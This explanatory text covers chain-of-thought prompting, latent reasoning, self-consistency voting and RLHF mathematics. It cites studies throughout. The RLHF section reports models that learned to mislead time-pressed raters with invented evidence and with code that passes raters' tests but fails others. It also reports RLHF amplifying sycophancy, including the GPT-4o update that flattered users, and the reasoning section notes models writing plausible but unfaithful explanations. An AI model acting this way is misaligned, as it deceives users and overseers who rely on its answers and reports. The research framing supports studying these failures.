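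Other models do seem to work on the question at the filler positions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose parameters are public. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 per cent. To see which values the network was working with, they converted the numbers inside it into token scores at each layer. When the question asked for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, tungsten's tended to appear early in the filler, carbon's later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got such a question wrong, it had usually retrieved both numbers but not added them.

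To test whether the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues replaced the filler's internal states with those from another system of equations. The other system's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model gave that answer in only 6 per cent of cases, so the filler influenced the output without fully determining it.

They also compared filler with written steps. With filler, intermediate values appeared at successive layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the theory, in which filler widens a single pass and written results allow one pass to build on another. For the five cups, a row of dots could give the model more room to merge shuffles, but the model could not use the dots to record the order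 after the hundredth shuffle and continue from there.

### Reasoning without writing

A model can also build on earlier results without putting them into words. In a looped transformer, the same block of layers runs several times before the model produces a token, so each round starts from the output of the previous one. Another method, Coconut, feeds the list of numbers from the top layer back in as the next input instead of converting it to a token. Both are forms of latent reasoning, which takes place in the network's internal numbers. As an intermediate approach, *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains a model to reason in special tokens that are not readable language.

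*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) describes a calculation as a graph in which each node depends on the results of earlier ones. Written reasoning can evaluate one node at a time, so the number of steps it needs grows with the size of the graph. Latent reasoning in a looped transformer can evaluate all nodes at the same depth together, so the number of loops grows only with the depth. To combine 1,024 shuffles, a written chain takes 1,024 updates, while a looped transformer that merges them in pairs could finish in ten rounds. But the network has to be wide enough to do all the merges in a round at once, and each loop reprocesses the whole text.

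Written reasoning has an advantage on problems where random choices help. Sampling a token at each step lets a model take a different path each time, which is useful for tasks such as estimating how many ways there are to colour a map. Xu and Sato prove that, under standard complexity assumptions, written reasoning with sampling can approximate some counts and distributions that latent reasoning without randomness cannot.

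A model can also combine the two. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, constructed a looped transformer that performs L steps of a calculation for every token it writes. With L = 10, it could do the same calculation but write the order of the cups only after every tenth shuffle, so the visible text would be a tenth as long. Zhou and Lu suspect such a model would be hard to train on text alone, because next-token prediction gives no direct feedback on the nine orders the model skips each time.

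Their construction does not show that any commercial model works this way, and they don't claim that one does. Baherwani and colleagues expect developers to pursue latent reasoning because it could make models cheaper to run. If a developer has not said whether its model loops internally, the number of reasoning tokens may not reflect how many steps of computation the model has done.

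## How to prompt for written reasoning, and what it gains

A model writes out steps when a worked solution is the likely continuation of its prompt. Between January and May 2022, researchers at Google and the University of Tokyo described three ways to use this. A user can put worked solutions in the prompt as examples, add a single phrase asking for steps, or sample several solutions and take the most common answer. Many models now write steps without being asked, so these methods help most with models that tend to answer immediately.

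### Worked examples

In few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, each example in the prompt contains a question, then the working, then the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares such prompts with ordinary ones that leave out the working. In one example, the question is how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first shows that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question, which is how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more.

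| Example in the prompt | The model's reply about the apples |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 27 |
| Working, then answer | 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, so the answer is 9 |

The written reasoning has to come before the answer. When Wei and colleagues put it after the answer, the models did about as well as with examples that had no reasoning.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" used the same eight handwritten examples for four of its five mathematics benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved 17.9 per cent with ordinary examples and 56.9 per cent with examples that showed the reasoning. The previous best was 55 per cent, from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second network that checked its solutions. On single-step problems, showing the reasoning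 made little difference or lowered the score. Examples by three different writers all gave large gains, which suggests that the exact wording mattered less.

At the time, the method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did with ordinary examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the necessary size has been falling, partly because developers now fine-tune models to write steps. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters can gain a great deal from the method.

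### A single phrase

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) found that a model could write useful reasoning steps without any examples in the prompt. The method, zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, uses the model twice. The first prompt gives the question and starts the answer with "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with its working. The second prompt repeats all of this text, including the working, and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", which the model completes.

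They tested text-davinci-002, a tuned version of GPT-3, on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems with several steps.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples without working | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The phrase helped more than eight ordinary examples but less than eight worked ones. Worked examples take effort to write, however, and Kojima and colleagues found that they helped less when they differed in type from the question. The phrase can be used unchanged with any type of question, but it doesn't always help. It raised the score from 31.3 to 52.4 per cent on a task similar to the five cups, which involved tracking three shuffled objects, but lowered it from 68.8 to 64.6 per cent on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about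 everyday life.

Some apparent gains came from the way the researchers extracted the answers. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the phrase seemed to raise the score from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent. When the researchers changed the wording used to extract the final answer, the model scored 54.3 per cent without reasoning steps and 52.3 per cent with them. The original 12.7 per cent is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the scoring program could not read many of the direct answers. Reading some of the replies marked wrong can help reveal this kind of error when comparing prompts.

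### Sampling several chains and taking a vote

A single chain of reasoning can go wrong at any step. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency, which samples several chains for the same question and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

One of their questions is about Henry's 60-mile bike trip. He stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One calculated 60 − 20 − 15, while the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Suppose that ten samples came out like this:

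| Calculation | Answer | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 − 20 − 15, or 45 − 20 | 25 | 4 |
| 60 − 20, leaving out the last 15 miles | 40 | 3 |
| 60 − 15, leaving out the first 20 miles | 45 | 2 |
| 20 + 15, the part of the trip outside the two stops | 35 | 1 |

The vote returns 25, although six of the ten chains are wrong.

In terms of probability, the vote estimates which answer is most likely once all the chains that lead to it are added together:

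P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain, answer | question), summed over all chains

Suppose a wrong chain has a probability of 0.10 and five different correct chains have 0.08 each. The correct answer is then four times as likely as the wrong one, but greedy decoding can still miss it because it follows only one chain.

Wang and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question, at temperature 0.7 for PaLM. Voting over the chains' answers raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. They suggest starting with 5 or 10 chains, which gave most of the gain. The 20-billion-parameter UL2 improved only from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent, since voting helps little when a model rarely finds the right answer.

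A vote picks the most common answer, whether or not it is right. If there are two possible answers and each chain is right 60 per cent of the time, a vote among 5 independent chains is right 68 per cent of the time, and a vote among 41 is right about 90 per cent of the time. If each chain is right only 40 per cent of the time, a vote among 5 is right 32 per cent of the time, and a vote among 41 about 10 per cent.

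When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right 30 per cent of the time and makes varied mistakes. If seven wrong answers split the other 70 per cent equally, 40 chains give the right answer about 12 votes and each wrong one about 4. But if half of all chains make the same mistake, that mistake gets about 20 votes and usually wins. The chess model that outplayed its sources also relied on varied mistakes.

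Unlike best-of-N sampling, a vote needs no program to score the answers. But it succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one, whereas pass@k requires the right answer to appear at least once. The answers must also be easy to compare, so voting suits numbers and multiple-choice letters better than essays. Wang and colleagues found that the share of chains that agree is a good guide to accuracy, so people can use a low share to pick out answers to check. A high share is less informative if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

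### Which tasks benefit

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured how much worse three open models perform when they have no room to write out reasoning steps. The tests used GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH, and two multiple-choice sets, MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science). They also used HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions and runs them. Each model answered 800 questions from each set except HumanEval, where it answered all 164.

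In one condition, Kurtulush told the models to answer directly and cut off their replies after 32 tokens (64 for MATH and 256 for HumanEval). In the other, Kurtulush asked for steps and allowed 2,048 tokens. Each cell shows the percentage correct without steps, the percentage correct with steps, and the gain in percentage points. Some gains are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
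|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 (+68.0) | 13.8 → 73.6 (+59.9) | 39.9 → 93.8 (+53.9) |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 (+67.5) | 4.7 → 63.3 (+58.6) | 31.9 → 87.3 (+55.4) |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 (+4.6) | 68.8 → 71.3 (+2.5) | 82.0 → 84.4 (+2.4) |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 (0.0) | 82.2 → 85.5 (+3.3) | 94.5 → 95.2 (+0.8) |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 (−28.7) | 51.8 → 61.0 (+9.1) | 62.2 → 85.4 (+23.2) |

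The gains on mathematics grew with the number of steps a problem required. On one-step GSM8K problems, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 54.2 per cent without written steps and 97.9 per cent with them. On problems requiring four to six steps, it scored 18.0 and 91.5 per cent. Kurtulush also changed the names and numbers in the problems to test whether the models had memorised the originals. The gains were still 60 to 65 points.

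An average gain of zero can hide many changes. On ARC-Challenge, steps corrected 39 of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers and spoiled 39 others.

The code results are the hardest to interpret. A 256-token function has room for some working, so the comparison is between writing code immediately and explaining it first. Kurtulush has no explanation for the smallest model's loss of 28.7 points. Without steps, that model also beat the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family by 12 points. This is unusual and suggests that the format of the replies may have affected the scores.

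A scoring error had already misled Kurtulush, whose early draft reported that writing out steps made the models much worse at MMLU and ARC-Challenge. The scoring program had taken the first standalone capital letter as the answer, so it usually recorded "A" when a reply discussed the options in order. Another error had put the largest model's HumanEval score without steps at 15.9 per cent instead of 62.2. The paper's breakdown of that model's code results by difficulty still averages 15.9 per cent, so it appears to use the uncorrected scores.

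Kurtulush's explanation is that mathematics needs a long series of dependent steps, while most knowledge questions do not. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the scores. Kurtulush gave each benchmark a rough label for the kind of computation it needs, then had another model label individual questions. Agreement between the two sets of labels was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, well below the planned 0.7. The models may also have seen MMLU and ARC-Challenge in training. They scored as high as 95 per cent on ARC-Challenge without written steps, which left little room for improvement. All three models are also small by current standards.

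*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a much broader survey, found the same pattern in 1,218 comparisons of prompting with and without steps, taken from 110 papers. Steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 per cent with steps and 56.1 without. In the survey's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, the largest gain on GSM8K was 66.9 points, close to Kurtulush's highest. The 12.3-point average for mathematics is much lower, probably because it mixes easy and hard tasks and models of very different ability.

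The benefit was narrow on MMLU, where up to 95 per cent of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the reply. Sprague and colleagues found no feature that predicted when writing out steps would help with the other items.

They also tested planning a solution separately from carrying it out. For mathematics problems, models wrote a plan as a Python program. The model then answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step, or a Python interpreter ran it. Answering directly from the plan often gave little of the benefit of written reasoning. Working through the plan gave much more, and running it in the interpreter worked best in most cases. So on these problems, written steps mainly help with the calculation, which an ordinary program does more reliably.

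Calderon and colleagues found that written reasoning often helps models recall stored facts, yet the gains on knowledge tests are small. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice question already lists the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it. Written reasoning may therefore help more with open questions about obscure facts than it does on MMLU.

### What leading models can do without steps

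In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues tested much stronger models. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), questions from 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Their prompts and limits on the output format prevented the models from writing any reasoning before the answer.

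Ward and colleagues estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes on tasks that the model gets right half the time. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time and read off the time where the curve crossed 50 per cent. GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning was about three minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 373 days since 2019, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 167 to 691 days.

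They also measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, used to solve it. When answering immediately, GPT-5.5 was right half the time on questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. This horizon doubled every 437 days.

Progress has been faster with written reasoning. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had earlier found that time horizons on software tasks doubled every 182 days. Over three years, that rate multiplies the horizon by about 65, compared with about 8 at the rate without written reasoning. METR has since reported a faster doubling time of about 3.6 months. Ward and colleagues found that the two trends diverged after GPT-4, and they conclude that most capability gains since then have come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning in a single forward pass.

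This conclusion is plausible, but the two trends come from different tasks. METR's agents can run programs and see the results during a long software task, while most questions in the main no-steps test have short answers. Some of the difference may therefore come from tools and practice on software rather than from written reasoning. The human times are also uncertain, because Ward and colleagues had measured times for only some questions and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the others. The trend was similar with measured times alone. They consider their figures a lower bound, because an immediate answer is an unusual format for a model trained to reason.

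A person with a calculator, pencil and paper can work out a lot in three minutes, so leading models can answer many everyday questions without writing out steps. But at the horizon a model is wrong half the time, which is too often for most uses.

### Asking a model that already writes steps

The large gains in Kurtulush's experiment came from letting models write out steps, and asking for the steps may add much less. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, gave models GSM8K questions and allowed replies longer than 32 tokens. Given only the question, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the steps without being asked and scored 88.6 per cent, compared with 23.1 per cent when Kurtulush cut its replies short.

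| Model | Question only | "Let's think step by step" | Best score with human-written examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The phrase added only about 2 points each for Qwen and for Mathstral, which its developers had trained for mathematics. It added 14 points for Llama, a general-purpose model that sometimes gives its answer first. Worked examples, the best method in 2022, lowered the scores of the two models that were already good at writing steps. Pushkin and colleagues think that copying the examples' style and format distracts such models from the problem. Examples that a model wrote itself worked better. Llama scored 84.4 per cent with 16 of its own worked solutions.

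Again, some low scores came from the scoring method. With a single example, Qwen scored 3.0 per cent when the scoring program looked for the dataset's answer format, and 86.9 per cent when the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer.

*Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) also found little benefit from asking for steps, because recent small models often begin with a phrase such as "Let's break this down into steps" anyway.

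Models trained to reason before they answer gain even less from being told to do so. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, asked eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each. Adding "Think step by step" to the prompt raised the average score by 2.9 per cent for o3-mini and 3.1 per cent for o4-mini, but lowered it by 3.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Replies took 20 to 80 per cent longer. These models are now old, but there is little reason to expect newer models that already reason at length to gain more.

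The five models without such training did better on average when Meincke and colleagues asked for steps than when they asked for an immediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, 13.5 per cent. But some models became less consistent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered far fewer questions correctly all 25 times. Asking for steps can therefore cause occasional errors on questions that a model would otherwise get right. These errors matter more in a system that answers the same routine question thousands of times than in a one-off calculation.

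Reasoning can improve a model's answers substantially even when asking for it gains little. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) stopped Qwen3-14B after different amounts of reasoning and took its best answer so far. On MMLU-Pro, a version of MMLU with ten options per question, it scored 50.4 per cent with no reasoning, 60.0 per cent after 512 tokens, 70.8 per cent after 2,048 and 76.6 per cent after 8,192. It scored 76.8 per cent when every chain ran to its end.

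Asking for shorter steps can help when the token limit is tight. When Carlon and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and reach a usable answer early, its score with a 512-token limit rose from 59.7 to 63.5 per cent. With a 2,048-token limit, any gain was too small to be sure of. Telling the model how many tokens it could use worked less well. On MMLU-Pro, its reasoning was typically about 900 tokens long whether the stated limit was 512 or 16,384.

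### Signs that the steps are not helping

A longer chain is not necessarily better. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled many chains from each of 25 models and paired short and long ones that followed the same plan for the same question. For 13 models trained to reason, the longer chains were 0.5 points less accurate on MATH problems, a negligible difference. Longer chains helped one family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, by 1.9 points. When extra text helped, it was usually a check of the work, such as putting the answer back into the problem. Restating or elaborating on earlier steps did not help.

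Models write longer chains of reasoning when a problem is hard for them, so long chains are wrong more often even if the extra length does no harm. Comparing all long chains with all short ones would therefore be misleading. If a prompt change doubles the length of the replies but the score stays the same, the added text is probably repetition, and asking the model to check its result may be more useful than asking for more detail.

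Written reasoning makes it easier to see errors that carry forward from one step to the next. Wei and colleagues read 50 reasoning chains that had led Google's LaMDA model to wrong answers on GSM8K. Of these, 46 per cent were right apart from a small error, such as a slip in arithmetic or a missing step. The rest had serious errors in understanding or coherence. A vote across samples can often outweigh scattered slips, and a calculator prevents the arithmetic ones, but a misreading of the question is more likely to recur in every sample.

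Sometimes a model goes wrong by answering before it has worked through the problem. Pushkin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B how much water a mixture of two fruit drinks contained. It first gave a wrong answer, 16 litres, and then correctly worked out 15, but it went on to invent further steps until it got back to 16. Asking for the answer only at the end of the reply makes this less likely.

A chain can also be a poor account of how the model reached its answer. Wang and Reid cite Turpin and colleagues, who found that models can write plausible reasons for an answer that a bias had produced, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right. How much the written steps matter seems to depend on the task. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict a model's final answer from its internal numbers as it reasoned. On easy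 questions, the networks could often make a rough guess from the start. When the model had to decide whether a digit appeared an odd or even number of times, their predictions were no better than chance until it had counted the last digit, which suggests that the model needed the steps.

### When to ask for steps

Asking for steps is useful when each part of the answer depends on an earlier result and the model would otherwise answer at once. Typical cases are calculations with several stages, schedules, logic puzzles and predicting what a program will do. The request can be a single sentence, as long as it tells the model to give the answer after the steps. If the model can run code, having it write a program for the calculation is usually better.

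If the model already writes its working or reasons before replying, the prompt doesn't need to ask for it. Removing anything that prevents the working, such as an instruction to give only the answer or a very low token limit, is more useful. For simple classification, everyday questions and multiple-choice tests of knowledge, a direct answer is usually about as accurate and takes much less computation. If a short answer matters enough to justify five or ten times the computation, you can sample five or ten chains of reasoning and take the most common answer.

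When it is unclear which case applies, a user can test both prompts on the same set of real questions and count how many answers the steps correct and how many they spoil. Suppose the steps correct 12 answers out of 100 and spoil 4, for a gain of 8 points. If steps made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. Confirming a gain of that size takes a few hundred questions, while gains like those on GSM8K show up in the first 20.

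## Training on human preferences, from comparisons to a tuned model

A person who asks "Which antibiotic should I take for my cold?" needs to hear that antibiotics don't work on colds. A model that can explain this may still name a drug most of the time. Supervised fine-tuning could help, but someone would have to write a good reply to this question and to thousands of others. Picking the better of two replies is quicker than writing one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on such choices.

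### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the best-known early example. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers, chosen partly for how well they recognised harmful text in a screening test. The researchers trained GPT-3 in three stages, on prompts mostly from OpenAI's customers.

| Stage | Training prompts | What the labellers supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | A good reply to each prompt | A model that follows instructions |
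| Reward modelling | About 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 of the model's replies | A network that can score any reply |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 | Nothing | A model tuned to write high-scoring replies |

Rankings save labour, because a ranking of four replies contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. But comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within one pass, learning details that did not carry over to new replies. Processing all the comparisons for each prompt together solved this.

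Labellers preferred the replies of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. In tasks such as summarising, where the reply should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

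The judges were mostly the same people whose rankings had trained the model, which could have biased the result. But labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. People preferred the small model's replies, but it did not know more than the large one. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

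Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these drops by mixing ordinary pre-training updates into the last stage.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced, so that it gives one number for a prompt and reply instead of a probability for every token. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects these numbers to people's choices. If replies A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

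P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. If one reply's reward is higher by 1, its probability is 0.73. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward leaves the probabilities the same. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the labellers' own example replies had an average reward of 0.

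Suppose reply A explains that antibiotics don't work on colds and reply B names a drug. A new reward model gives A 0.2 and B 0.5, but a labeller prefers A. The fit then goes as follows:

1. The model's probability for the labeller's choice is 1 / (1 + exp(0.3)) = 0.43.
2. The loss is −ln 0.43, or 0.85.
3. The loss falls fastest if A's reward rises and B's falls by equal amounts, in proportion to 1 − 0.43 = 0.57.
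4. With a step size of 0.5, each reward moves by 0.29, so A now has 0.49 and B has 0.21.
5. The probability of the labeller's choice is now 0.57, and the loss is 0.57 too.

The training program adjusts the network's parameters rather than the two rewards directly, so the rewards of similar replies also change. With only this one comparison, the loss would keep falling for as long as the gap between the two rewards widened. When labellers disagree, their split determines the best-fitting gap. If 73 per cent prefer A, it is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

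Labellers often disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72 per cent accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70 per cent. A reward model can thus predict a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller can.

### What raters can and cannot judge

Raters can tell whether a reply follows the instruction, stays on topic and has a suitable tone. They have more trouble judging anything that depends on facts outside the reply. For example, Ouyang and colleagues stopped asking raters whether a reply was potentially harmful because answering required too much guessing about how someone would use the text.

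Errors that raters miss can earn as much reward as correct answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of training on such a reward. They tuned one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, or 10 minutes for each program, and were paid more for correct judgments. The changes in approval are in percentage points.

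| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The answers themselves became barely more accurate. Each question had two options, so the raters did worse than chance after the model was tuned on the first reward. The tuned model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the raters' own tests but failed others.

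The time limit explains part of this. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The programming reward also only approximated human judgement. A program earned it by passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. With more time or better tools, raters would probably have caught more errors. But commercial raters also work under time pressure, and nobody in the experiment had set out to train a misleading model.

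Sycophancy enters the reward in a similar way. A rater may prefer a reply that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's mistaken belief. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a reply that agrees with a user's mistaken belief about antibiotics to one that corrects it. A reward model that fits their choices scores the agreeing reply higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

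Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, looked for such leads in public reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The model that wrote the replies had been told to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what it would write without those instructions. Still, the lead predicted the effect of optimisation. When the researchers used the reward model for best-of-N sampling and raised N, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had the lead and fell on the others.

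They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, since that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief. Nobody has tested this yet, but it matters for any product that learns from its users' ratings.

One such product went wrong in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt"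 slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it three days later.

### The objective and its optimum

A model tuned only to maximise reward would end up giving the single highest-scoring reply every time. To prevent this, RLHF also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. For a given prompt, write π₀(y) for the starting probability of reply y and π(y) for the tuned model's. The objective is

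expected reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The tuned model comes first in this divergence, so the penalty is large when the tuned model often writes something that the starting model would almost never write. The logarithms below are natural, which makes the unit the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible π has a simple form:

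π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z

Now put this into the objective. The expected reward contains the average of β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)], and the penalty subtracts the average of β ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]. The π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

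objective = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The term β ln Z does not depend on π. The other term is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

Suppose a model has three possible replies to the question about the cold. A reply naming a drug has probability 0.70 and reward 0, a reply of only "see a doctor" has probability 0.25 and reward 1, and a reply explaining why antibiotics won't help has probability 0.05 and reward 3.

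| β | Names a drug | "See a doctor" | Explains | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 2.74 | 2.37 |

For β = 1, the weights are 0.70 × 1 = 0.70, 0.25 × e = 0.68 and 0.05 × e³ = 1.00. They add up to 2.38, and dividing each by this sum gives 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42. For β = 0.5, the exponents double, so the weights are 0.70, 1.85 and 20.17.

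The optimum balances reward against penalty. With β = 1, the explanation has a reward of 3 and a penalty of ln(0.42/0.05) = 2.13, for a net score of 0.87. The other two replies also have net scores of 0.87, so moving probability from one reply to another can't raise the average net score.

The same formula amplifies small biases. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user 20 per cent of the time, and the agreeing reply has the same lead of 0.41. At β = 1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 1.5, and the model agrees 27 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model agrees 94 per cent of the time, even though 40 per cent of raters preferred the correction.

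Shapira and colleagues prove that when there are many replies of each kind, tuning multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply over a correcting one by the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies, divided by the same average over correcting replies. When β is small, a few agreeing replies with very high rewards can dominate the first average. Flattery can then increase even on a prompt where correcting replies have the higher average reward.

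A reply that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, because the formula multiplies the starting probability and no reward can raise a product of zero. Giving the reply any probability would also make the penalty infinite. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, but a very small probability has much the same effect. A reply that starts at one in a trillion needs a reward about 28β higher to become as likely as one that starts near 1, and training would almost certainly never sample and score it. RLHF therefore needs a starting model that already gives good replies more than a negligible probability, which is one reason to do supervised fine-tuning first.

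### PPO, direct preference optimisation and best-of-N

Nobody can compute the optimum directly for a real model, because Z is a sum over every possible reply. Developers instead use methods that approach the optimum or replace it.

In **proximal policy optimisation (PPO)**, the method used to train InstructGPT, the model answers a prompt and the reward model scores the answer. The training program subtracts β ln[π/π₀] for each token and compares the result with the prediction of another network, the value network. If the result is better than predicted, the program makes the tokens of that answer slightly more likely, and if it is worse, slightly less likely. PPO also limits each update so that the model stays close to its recent version. Training usually requires keeping four networks in memory: the model being trained, a copy of the starting model, the reward model and the value network.

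**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** needs no separate reward model. It uses the equation that expresses the reward through π* and π₀. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between two rewards counts, so β ln Z cancels, which leaves

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] + β ln[π(B)/π₀(B)]))

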